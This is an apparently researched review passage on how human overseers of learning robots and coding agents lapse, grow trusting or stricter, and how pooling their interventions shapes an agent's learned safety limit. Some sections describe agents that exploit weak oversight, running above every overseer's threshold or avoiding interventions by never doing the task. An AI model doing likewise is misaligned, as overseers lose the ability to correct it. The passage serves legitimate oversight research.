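Performance seems to decline less over time on work that requires judgment than on spotting a faint flash, though the results vary a lot. Gyles and colleagues showed people a column of four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds and asked whether the numbers came from the "signal" distribution, as they did on 20% of trials. By the last four minutes, people lapsed more often and were less likely to guess "signal" when they lapsed. But they also estimated the average of the numbers more precisely, and these changes partly cancelled out, so their answers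 hardly changed. In 1984, Warm and colleagues even found that detections rose over time when the rule for a signal was complex, although others failed to replicate this. Supervising an arm is probably more like judging a set of readings than detecting a flash, which is a reason to expect a modest decline in overseers.

Gyles and colleagues think that people's thresholds rise because they adapt to how rarely signals occur. In their experiment, one trial in five contained a signal. With an agent that has already learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate is about one observation in 100,000. An overseer who has watched for days without seeing a signal may therefore need far more evidence before stepping in than any laboratory participant did.

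Existing studies of human interventions don't settle whether an overseer's threshold moves during a session. Korkmaz and Bıyık, and Teegavarapu and colleagues, used shared parameters for all participants. These parameters average over each whole session as well as over people, so they can't show such a change.

### One overseer for several robots

An alert overseer can still miss a danger by watching the wrong robot. If B watches four arms in equal turns, and a danger on one of them lasts less than a second, B will be looking at that arm only about a quarter of the time. For dangers that brief, B's curve levels off at 25%, as if λ were 0.75. Longer dangers are less of a problem, because B gets back to the arm before they end.

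In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) assume that people get tired and cannot concentrate on many robots at once, so the robots should ask for help. At every time step, a program gives each robot a priority score and sends any free human to the unassisted robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. Once a person starts helping a robot, they stay for a minimum time to prevent constant switching.

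The version that Hoque and colleagues recommend gives priority to robots that have already failed and need a reset, then to robots in situations where their policy is uncertain, and then to robots with a high estimated probability of failing. For an initial period, the failed robots wait instead, because the humans' time is better spent on demonstrations while the policy is still poor.

The team tested this with 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors on three tasks, including a walking humanoid and a robot hand that turns a cube. The fleet earned up to 8.8 times as much total reward per unit of human time as it did with other ways of assigning help. Despite this large gain in efficiency, a robot that is about to fail can wait behind one that is merely uncertain, and on the cube task the recommended version led to more failures than the alternatives.

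The gain was also small in a test with two human supervisors and four robot arms, where the recommended version was narrowly ahead. Hoque and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a person may choose arbitrarily between two equally good ways to push a block, which leaves the robot uncertain although it needs no help. The simulated supervisors were trained programs, and the method assumes that supervisors are identical, know the state of every robot and switch between robots without delay. The experiments show that the way attention is rationed matters, but they do not measure how workload affects a person's threshold or lapse rate.

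Hoque and colleagues' method would still help with lapses in one respect, because it trains the robots only on actions that a human carried out. A robot's unassisted actions therefore never count as approved. The data set for a Blocker could similarly leave out actions taken while a camera showed the overseer looking elsewhere.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with software still in development, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because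 her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and did not predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take control. The operator had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. An attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

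A camera faced the operator, so the investigators could measure her attention directly, whereas laboratory studies of lapses usually have to infer attention from missed signals. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

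Her threshold made little difference. An operator who would have taken over at a risk of 0.3 and one who would have waited until 0.8 would both have hit the pedestrian if neither was looking. The record of takeovers could not have revealed the problem. After each takeover, operators pressed an icon to show whether the situation had been hazardous or the car had merely behaved oddly. But when there was no takeover, the record did not show whether the operator had watched that stretch of road and found it acceptable or had not watched it at all.

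The NTSB also blamed Uber's oversight of its operators. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made note-taking easier. The operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and there was no second person in the car who might notice a hazard or the operator's inattention.

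Uber's cars had inward-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat, and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds.

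The crash is a single case involving deliberate distraction, so it provides little evidence of how often overseers lapse. It also does not illustrate the vigilance decrement. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and had had time for seven hours' sleep the night before, and according to the NTSB, fatigue was not a factor. The agency attributed her long distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails.

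## Trust and the agent's apparent competence

Besides making overseers complacent, an agent's good record can change how they respond to what they do see. An overseer who has watched a robot arm pass a glass jar safely fifty times may let it pass a little closer the next time. Researchers who study automation call this confidence "trust" and usually measure it by asking people how far they would rely on the machine. Most of their evidence comes from experiments with robots and simulators whose abilities stayed fixed, so it doesn't directly show how people respond to an agent that is still learning.

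### Trust and what is at stake

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) asked people to clear a table together with a robot arm. The table held three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. If the robot succeeded, the team earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the robot dropped the object, the team lost nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. An intervention always scored zero.

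These points imply a different threshold for each object. By the earlier formula τ = F / (F + M), a person should take the glass from the robot if the chance of a drop exceeds 3 / (3 + 9), or 0.25. The threshold is 0.33 for the can and 1 for a bottle, which means never stepping in for a bottle. The researchers built their model from the decisions of 222 people who did this task online with videos of the robot. As expected, they intervened most often for the glass and least often for the bottles.

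They also intervened less when they trusted the robot more, especially for the glass. Chen and colleagues explain this with a belief b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed, which rises with trust. The probability that the person lets the robot continue is

P(let it continue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), with v = b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for failure)

If b rises from 0.75 to 0.9, v for the glass rises from 0 to 1.8, and the chance of an intervention falls from 50% to 14%. For a bottle, the same gain in confidence reduces the chance only from 32% to 29%. Trust therefore has the largest effect on the decisions in which a mistake would do the most harm.

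In this model, people who trust the robot think a drop is less likely, but they do not accept more danger. From outside, this looks like a higher threshold, and a misleading camera view has the same effect. If overseer B has a threshold of 0.5 but has come to believe that every risk is 20% smaller than the yardstick shows, B will step in only when the risk score reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63.

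B may be right. The risk score uses only the arm's speed and its distance from the jar, so it ignores how well the arm now steers. If the agent has become safer at a given speed and distance, B's judgment is more accurate than the score, and what looks like a laxer threshold is a sensible use of experience. B's confidence becomes a safety problem when it grows faster than the agent's skill or extends to tasks on which the agent has no record.

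Chen and colleagues' data from the first 222 people are weak evidence for the role of trust. Their model with trust had a log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where higher is better) of −153.37, compared with −156.40 for a model without it. This is an improvement of about 3.0, but the trust model uses three more adjustable parameters to predict decisions, and by the usual rule of thumb it would need an improvement of about 3.9 to be convincing.

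A second experiment provides better evidence because it varied the robot's record directly. Of 201 new participants online, about half worked with a robot that reached for the glass first. The others worked with one that began with the bottles, to build trust, and left the glass until last. Neither robot dropped anything. People who had already seen the robot handle the bottles intervened 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. With a real robot arm and 20 participants, the reductions were 71% and 100%.

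The robot had earned this leniency largely by handling plastic bottles, which is weak evidence that it can hold a wine glass. An overseer could overgeneralize in the same way during training, giving an agent that has mastered slow, routine movements too much freedom when it first tries a fast one.

### How trust rises and falls

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, tracked trust over a longer series of tasks. Eleven students each supervised 60 trials of a simulated mobile robot collecting items from grocery shelves. When the robot tried an item on its own, it succeeded 96% of the time if the path was clear and 75% if something was in the way. Sometimes it asked for help instead. The students could also interrupt it and take over with a joystick. Throughout, they also had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball.

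After each item, the students rated their trust on an 11-point scale. The researchers modelled the new trust level as 0.92 times the old level plus an amount that depended on what had just happened. For hard items, this amount was +0.78 after a success, −0.43 after a failure and +0.52 after a request for help. After an interruption, it was −0.12 for both easy and hard items.

For a student whose trust stands at 7, the model gives the following results:

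| What happens with a hard item | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 7.2 |
| The robot asks for help | 7.0 |
| The student interrupts | 6.3 |
| The robot fails | 6.0 |

It would take four successes in a row to make up for one failure. Chen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. The people who trusted the robot most lost the most trust when it failed.

Interruptions lowered trust even though they ended the attempt before anyone could see whether the robot would have failed. Because of this, overseers who start with similar thresholds could finish a training run much further apart, even though they watched the same agent. Overseer A, who stops the arm early, rarely sees it succeed and has little reason to become less strict. Overseer C lets the same arm continue, sees it succeed most of the time, and becomes more confident in it. The study had only 11 participants, so its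 estimate of the drop in trust after an interruption is too uncertain to show how strong this effect would be.

Trust had a moderate effect on how often students interrupted the robot. For a hard item and a typical score of 8 out of 10 for engagement with the second task's moving ball, the modelled chance of an interruption is 18% when trust is 5 and 9% when trust is 9. For easy items it stays below 1%. Engagement with the second task mattered more. At a trust level of 7, the chance of interrupting a hard attempt is 13% for a student whose engagement is 8 and 43% for one whose engagement is 4. In an earlier study without a second task, the team saw interruptions in 17.3% of cases, compared with 9.5% in this one. The students who seemed most willing to rely on the robot may just have been busy with the second task.

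### Steady automation and missed failures

Being busy also matters in the classic experiments on complacency. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Participants had ten seconds to catch any fault the system missed. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which the system missed two when its reliability was high and seven when it was low. Reliability stayed constant for one group, at either high or low, and switched every ten minutes for the other.

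The two groups began at a similar level. After the fourth block, the people with changing automation caught more than 80% of the faults that the system missed, while those with steady automation continued to do much worse. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned off the automated monitoring. The steady-automation group improved but did not catch up.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with 40 people in total. The difference in fault detection between automation with constant reliability and automation with changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, because everyone then detected the faults very efficiently.

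That last result suggests that the steady automation affected people's attention more than their threshold. They could still recognise a fault, but with two other tasks to do, they seem to have stopped checking the gauges often enough. In terms of the curve, the main change was a rise in λ.

When the automation's reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference to complacency. People whose automation missed seven of every 16 faults were about as complacent as those whose automation missed two. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but trust in a good record clearly doesn't fully explain complacency. People also seem to stop checking a system once its behaviour no longer changes. Overseers might therefore stay more alert with an agent that improves and relapses during training than with one stuck at a mediocre level.

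### When a better record makes people stricter

An agent's competence can also raise the standard that people apply to it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

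Each participant watched the dog behave this way for two rounds and rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). In the third round, every dog took the detour, whatever it had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues then compared the ratings for the first step of that round, which was identical in all three conditions.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same step |
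|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded a step from a dog that used to walk through the green squares, and punished the same step from a dog that had behaved better. But strictness did not keep rising with competence. Ratings for the "alright" and "good" dogs did not differ significantly, and the "alright" dogs had the lower average.

MacGlashan and colleagues think that people judge an action by its advantage, which is how much better its result is than what they expect from the agent's usual behaviour. A detour worth 5 points would have an advantage of +3 for a dog whose usual route is worth 2 and −3 for a dog whose usual route is worth 8. This fits the ratings of the bad and good dogs but not those of the alright dogs, whose detour was exactly what people had come to expect and should have been rated near zero. Perhaps the participants also punished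 the dog for failing to improve.

An overseer who judged risk in this way would change standards as the agent learned. The overseer would allow a move at risk 0.4 as progress if the agent's usual risk was 0.6, but block the same move as a relapse if its usual risk was 0.1. The early labels would therefore be more lenient than the later ones, whereas growing trust would make the later ones more lenient.

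The two groups of participants had different jobs, which may explain the conflict. The people at the table had to predict whether the robot would drop the glass, and a good record is relevant to that prediction. The people with the dog were teaching, and teachers expect more from a pupil who has done well. Overseers who intervene in robot training do both jobs, so one might relax as the agent improves while another becomes more demanding, because nobody told them which job came first. Neither team varied the purpose of the feedback, so this explanation is a guess. The dog's detour was also inefficient but not dangerous, and people may be less inclined to judge an agent against its own record when something can break.

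### When dangers become rare

As an agent improves, its overseers see fewer dangerous moments, and rarity itself affects judgment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in the best-known experiment, a mock baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), reducing the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1% made people miss targets four times as often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that when at most one trial in ten contains a target, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of them.

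Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in the clinic than in the session. The images were the same, so harder cases cannot explain the difference.

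Driving is closer to an overseer's task than reading mammograms is, because the scene moves and there is little time to react. Drivers too miss rare hazards more often than common ones. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* extends the finding to the most serious hazards.

Part of the effect is a higher threshold. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, describes the effect as largely a more "conservative" criterion. But people also stop searching sooner, and eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that they look at fewer objects, so the effect resembles a rise in λ as well as in τ.

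The higher threshold is partly reasonable. Suppose B sees a twitch of the arm that is 20 times as common before a collision as in safe movement. If half of all movements end in a collision, the twitch means a 95% chance of one. If only one movement in a hundred does, the chance is about 17%. With a threshold of 50%, B would respond to the twitch by stepping in early in training but not later, without having become more tolerant of risk. Staying out is a mistake only if a collision is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. With a costly robot it may well be, in which case B's threshold was too high from the start and the change in the agent only revealed the error.

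Levari and colleagues (2018) found that rarity had the opposite effect. As targets became less common, people started reporting cases they would previously have passed. An overseer who did this would begin to block moves that were acceptable earlier in training, and the intervention rate would fall more slowly than the danger.

Feedback may determine which effect occurs. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognize cancerous blood cells, cites evidence that feedback can change the direction of the effect when people don't know in advance how common the targets are. A plausible reason is that feedback exposes false alarms. When targets are rare, a screener who learns after each decision whether it was right finds that most doubtful cases are harmless and becomes reluctant to report them. Without feedback, nothing stops the screener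 from counting milder and milder cases as threats.

Overseers of a live agent are in between, because they get feedback only on the moves they allow. If C lets the arm pass close to the jar and nothing breaks, C learns that such moves are usually safe, but if A blocks the move, nobody finds out what would have happened. Missed dangers are therefore the more likely problem when overseers allow most doubtful moves and see how they end. Overseers' idea of danger is more likely to widen when they block early or label recorded clips that stop before the outcome. It should also be more likely to widen for loosely defined dangers, such as "moving too aggressively", than for dangers defined by a specific distance from the jar.

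### Experienced users of a coding agent

People who use AI agents at work provide evidence on a much larger scale, although they supervise finished products instead of agents in training. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can also let the agent run without approval and interrupt it when necessary. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

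If experience had only raised people's thresholds, interruptions should have become rarer. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the beginning.

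The interruptions are poor evidence about safety thresholds in any case, because users mostly stepped in to get the work done. When Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for interrupting, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users of the web agent that Huq and colleagues studied also stepped in mostly to get the work done.

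Approvals are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and cites this as a sign that manual review can become habitual. The company was justifying a change to its product, and it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97% of commands are harmless, an attentive user would also approve 97%. The overall rate does not show how many of the harmful commands users reject, which is what matters here.

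### What a falling intervention rate can mean

The same problem arises when interventions become rarer during training. The agent may have learned, but the overseer may also have become more lenient or stopped paying attention. MacGlashan and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in animal-style training, where trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, which could be a response to better behaviour or a result of fatigue.

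A simple model shows how complete the ambiguity can be. Let the peak risk of an episode be the highest risk it would reach if nobody intervened, and suppose that it follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that small risks are common and large ones increasingly rare. This distribution has no upper limit, so the risk scale here is open-ended and does not stop at 1. If the overseer steps in whenever the risk passes τ, the share of episodes with an intervention is

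exp(−τ / m)

With τ = 0.5 and m = 0.25, the overseer intervenes in 13.5% of episodes. The table shows three ways this rate can fall to 5.0%. In the third, the overseer misses 63% of episodes entirely.

| | Start | Agent improves | Threshold rises | Lapses increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean peak risk m | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Threshold τ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Lapse rate λ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
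| Episodes with an intervention | 13.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Onset risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Episodes that pass 0.5 with no intervention | 0% | 0% | about 9% | about 9% |

Onset risk distinguishes a better agent from a more lenient overseer. If the agent has improved, the overseer still steps in at 0.5 but does so less often, whereas an overseer who has become more lenient waits until 0.75. A few interventions are enough to detect the difference. At an intervention rate of 5%, 200 episodes contain about ten interventions, and with a within-overseer noise of 0.1, their average onset risk would be accurate to about 0.03.

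These figures assume that the risk rises gradually and the overseer intervenes as it crosses the threshold. When an agent proposes whole actions, as in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments, the risk can jump from low to high in one step. If risk is exponentially distributed with mean m, the average onset risk is then τ + m. It starts at 0.75, falls to 0.67 if the agent improves, and rises to 1.0 if the threshold rises. The direction of the change still distinguishes the two explanations, but an onset risk of 0.75 no longer implies a threshold of 0.75.

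Onset risk is much less useful for detecting lapses. If an overseer ignores most episodes but reacts normally to the rest, onset risk stays the same, just as it would if the agent had improved. To detect lapses, researchers also have to score the episodes in which nobody intervened. If the agent has improved, none of those episodes should score above 0.5. If the threshold has risen, some will score above 0.5 but none above 0.75. If the overseer has lapsed, the scores can reach any level.

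An agent may improve, and its overseer may become more lenient as a result. This may have happened among Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session inside the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate, which Anthropic had Claude assess, is evidence that the agent improved, but staff may also have let more doubtful actions pass.

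When both changes happen at once, the drop in the intervention rate overstates the agent's progress. If the mean peak risk m falls to 0.167 and the threshold τ rises to 0.75, interventions drop from 13.5% of episodes to 1.1%. A researcher who assumed that the threshold was still 0.5 would conclude that m had fallen to 0.11, a third below its true value.

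## What pooling mixed thresholds does to the learned constraint

A change in one person's threshold is hard to detect from the intervention rate, and harder once several people's decisions are pooled, meaning that the agent is trained on them as if one person had made them all. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies collective learning across 96 robots. Operators take over from several robots, and their corrections update one shared policy. The software marks each stored action as the policy's or a human's, but the mark doesn't show which human.

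Much of pooling's effect on a safety limit has to be derived theoretically. The training studies used a single operator, a simulated expert, or labels that do not identify who gave them, so they did not directly measure the effect of mixed thresholds.

### A shallower curve

Suppose that thresholds across a large staff follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σb (the between-overseer spread), and that every overseer judges risk with noise σw. Whoever is on duty has a threshold of μ + d and perceives a risk of r + e, where d and e are independent random amounts. This person steps in when r + e exceeds μ + d, which is the same as d − e being less than r − μ. The difference between two independent normal amounts is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. The pooled probability is therefore

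P(step in at risk r) = Φ((r − μ)/√(σw² + σb²))

The pooled curve has the same shape as the curve of a single overseer who judges risk less precisely. With μ = 0.5, σw = 0.05 and σb = 0.15, √(σw² + σb²) is 0.158, so the pooled curve is about 3.2 times shallower than any individual's. The table gives the risk at which each curve reaches a given chance of intervention.

| Chance of intervention | One overseer with τ = 0.5 | Pooled staff |
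|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.58 | 0.76 |

A Blocker trained on these decisions learns the shallow curve. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs by minimising cross-entropy, an error measure that is especially high for confident mistakes. For moves that look alike, the average error is lowest when the Blocker's score equals the share of them that overseers block. Given enough data, a Blocker that stops every move with at least a 5% chance of an intervention will therefore block moves with a risk of 0.24 or more. Only about 4% of the staff have thresholds that low. With the same rule, a Blocker trained on one overseer with a threshold of 0.5 would block moves with a risk of 0.42 or more.

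The low cut-off is meant to prevent missed catastrophes, but it also makes the Blocker stricter the more the overseers disagree, even if their average threshold stays the same. Researchers may then have to raise the cut-off before the agent can learn anything. If the task requires moves at risk 0.4, a Blocker trained on the single overseer allows them at a cut-off of 5%. After pooling, the cut-off would have to rise to about 26%, which leaves less room for the Blocker's own mistakes.

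Even with a cut-off of 0.5, a Blocker can block moves that most overseers would allow. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues reweighted the training examples so that blocked and allowed moves had equal total weight. A Blocker trained this way gives a score of 0.5 to moves that overseers block as often as they block moves in general. If they block 1% of all moves, a cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a 1% chance of intervention, and the pooled limit falls to 0.13.

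The spread of 0.15 is an assumption. It is probably too high for a team that shares a written rule and might be too low for a team without one, such as the participants in Korkmaz and Bıyık's study, who received no instructions on how often to intervene.

### How the training method sets the limit

With only three overseers, the pooled curve looks more like a staircase. Suppose A, B and C work equal shifts and, ignoring noise, block actions whose risk exceeds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. Nobody blocks up to a risk of 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.5, only A blocks, so a third of the labels are blocks. The share rises to two thirds between 0.5 and 0.8, and above 0.8 everyone blocks. Different training methods learn very different limits from these labels.

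| Training method | Highest risk the agent runs |
|---|---|
| Block whatever most overseers block | 0.5 |
| Average the onset risks, with equal numbers from each overseer | 0.53 |
| Average the onset risks, with peak risk spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.44 |
| Penalise interventions lightly | 1.0 |
| Penalise interventions moderately | 0.8 |
| Penalise interventions heavily | 0.3 |
| Avoid every intervention | 0.3 |

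The majority's limit is the middle threshold, here B's. This limit depends on the roster and would jump to 0.8 if C worked more than half of the shifts.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) sets its threshold by averaging. In this imitation learning method, a person lets the learner drive until it enters a situation they consider unsafe, then takes over and steers it back. The learner is a group of neural networks, and its "doubt" measures how much their outputs vary in a given situation. The software records the doubt at every takeover. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these records, because the policies driving at that stage resemble the finished one.

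In Kelly and colleagues' simulation of a road with parked cars, this threshold separated safe situations from dangerous ones fairly well. The trained policy had 12 times fewer collisions per metre and 20 times fewer road departures when it started from situations below the threshold than when it started above it. The team also used the threshold to map where the policy would be safe. Raising it by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas count as safe, and lowering it made the maps too cautious. Pooling overseers with different thresholds could therefore make the maps unsafe or too cautious by shifting the average, although the method assumes a single expert.

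Doubt is the learner's own uncertainty, so it is not the same as the risk score, but the averaging works in the same way for both. If A, B and C contribute equal numbers of interventions, the average onset risk is the mean of their thresholds, 0.53. But equal shifts do not produce equal numbers of interventions. If the peak risk of an episode is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, A intervenes in 70% of episodes, B in 50% and C in 20%. The average is then

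(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8)/(0.7 + 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.44

A now supplies half of the interventions and C only a seventh. This imbalance grows as the agent improves. Once the agent's peak risk stays at or below 0.6, C stops intervening, A supplies three quarters of the interventions, and the average falls to 0.35, although no overseer's threshold has changed. Using only the last quarter of the takeovers makes the imbalance worse, because the agent is at its best then, and also makes the result depend on who worked last. If all of those takeovers came from C's shifts, the learned threshold would be 0.8.

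An agent that learns from penalties can end up at any of several limits. Suppose riskier behaviour earns more reward, for instance because a faster arm finishes more jobs. The agent cannot tell which overseer is on duty, so its expected reward at risk r is r minus c times the chance of an intervention. Its best choice is either exactly one of the three thresholds or the maximum risk of 1.0.

| Risk | Who steps in | Payoff | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
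|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | nobody | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | A | 0.5 − c/3 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | A and B | 0.8 − 2c/3 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | everyone | 1 − c | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When the penalty c is below 0.6, the agent runs at 1.0, above all three overseers' thresholds. Between 0.6 and 0.75 it runs at 0.8, and above 0.75 it drops to 0.3. It never settles at B's threshold of 0.5, the compromise between the overseers. Splitting its time equally between 0.3 and 0.8 would carry the same one-in-three chance of an intervention as running at 0.5, but would earn 0.55 on average instead of 0.5.

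Adding a little noise to each overseer (σ = 0.05) removes another option, running at around 0.8, because the agent now has to stay some way below a threshold to benefit from it. At a penalty of about c = 0.79, the agent goes directly from 1.0 to about 0.24. A small change to the penalty could then take the agent from ignoring every overseer to being more careful than A.

The result also depends on whether the agent keeps its reward when someone steps in. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the penalty replaces the reward, so the payoff at 0.5 is (2/3) × 0.5 − c/3. The agent then runs at B's threshold if c is below 0.1 and at A's if c is higher.

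Real penalties vary just as widely. When Saunders and colleagues trained agents without blocking for comparison, they made the penalty in Pong and Road Runner much larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so that causing a catastrophe would never be worth it. They couldn't do this in Space Invaders, because the learning algorithm clipped every reward and penalty to +1 or −1. With overseers like A, B and C, the same approach could teach an agent overseer A's limit in one game and a much looser limit in another.

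### Why strict avoidance follows the strictest overseer

The last row of the table of training methods follows from an argument by Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They describe a policy by how much of its time the agent spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. If the agent may use any mixture of actions, the set of achievable time shares forms a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in a great many dimensions. The overall chance of intervention is a weighted sum:

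I = sum over all pairs of (share of time on the pair) × (chance of intervention there)

Because this sum is linear, it is lowest on one face of the solid, which can be a corner, an edge or a flat side.

Suppose the arm can run at risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0. A policy gives each risk level a share, and the five shares add up to one. The chance of an intervention is a third of the share at 0.5, plus two thirds of the share at 0.8, plus the whole share at 1.0. This chance is zero only when all three of those shares are zero, which leaves the face containing every mixture of 0.1 and 0.3.

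Any nonzero chance of intervention produces the same face. If A worked one shift in a thousand and stopped every move at 0.5, the chance of intervention there would be 0.001 instead of 0.333, but the face would not change. Pronovost and colleagues analyse a single expert. Their argument extends to a group because the pooled chance of intervention is the average of the members' chances, which is zero only where every member's chance is zero. Strict avoidance therefore gives each overseer a veto. In practice, an agent might never meet an overseer who works so rarely during training, and then that overseer's veto would have no effect.

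The limit may even fall below 0.3. Pronovost and colleagues point out that the learned constraint also excludes actions that nobody blocks if they make a later intervention unavoidable. If the arm is moving too fast at risk 0.25 to stop before it reaches 0.3, the agent has to avoid that speed as well.

All of this assumes that the agent can avoid interventions completely. With noisy overseers it can't, because the curve Φ never quite reaches zero, and an agent trained only to avoid interventions would seek the least risky behaviour it could find. Pronovost and colleagues tested noise in simulation. When the simulated expert failed to react 90% of the time, their own method, RIFT, still completed the task in 99% of runs, while RLIF, which only penalises interventions, completed it in 45%. RIFT does better because it also keeps the agent close to an existing policy that is already partly competent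 at the task.

These missed reactions resemble the effect of B and C on A's rule. At a risk of 0.4, A always blocks and the other two never do, so by A's standard two in three dangerous actions go unpunished. Pronovost and colleagues explain that random misses of this kind shrink the expected penalty without changing which actions it applies to. Their results therefore give some reason to think an agent could still learn A's limit from mixed shifts. But a completed task does not show which limit the agent respected, and the study had no human overseers.

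Strict avoidance can also stop an agent from completing its task. In a simulated moon landing, the expert intervened if the craft descended too fast near the ground. The agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid the ground altogether, while the one trained with RIFT learned to land. An arm could likewise avoid all of A's interventions by never going near the jar.

Programmers can cause strict avoidance by accident. In another moon-landing test, Pronovost and colleagues ended the episode at every intervention and set the penalty for interventions to zero. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed, because ending an episode early removes all the reward the agent could have earned later. Their own method also ends the episode but still counts the value of what would have followed. With A, B and C as overseers, this choice alone could determine whether the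 agent follows A or ignores all three.

### Opposite limits for equal hazards

So far, the overseers have shared the same scenes. Suppose instead that A supervises every arm in a laboratory and C every arm in a warehouse. The Blocker never receives the overseer's name, but the floor and lighting in its camera images reveal the site. It can therefore learn to block at risks of 0.3 and above in the laboratory and 0.8 and above in the warehouse. It would then block an arm at risk 0.6 almost every time in the laboratory and almost never in the warehouse.

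The hazards in the laboratory and the warehouse are equal, so the difference in limits comes entirely from who supervised each site. Different limits might be reasonable if the laboratory were full of glass and the warehouse full of cardboard. The same thing could happen with day and night shifts if the lighting differs, or with two models of robot if each has its own supervisor.

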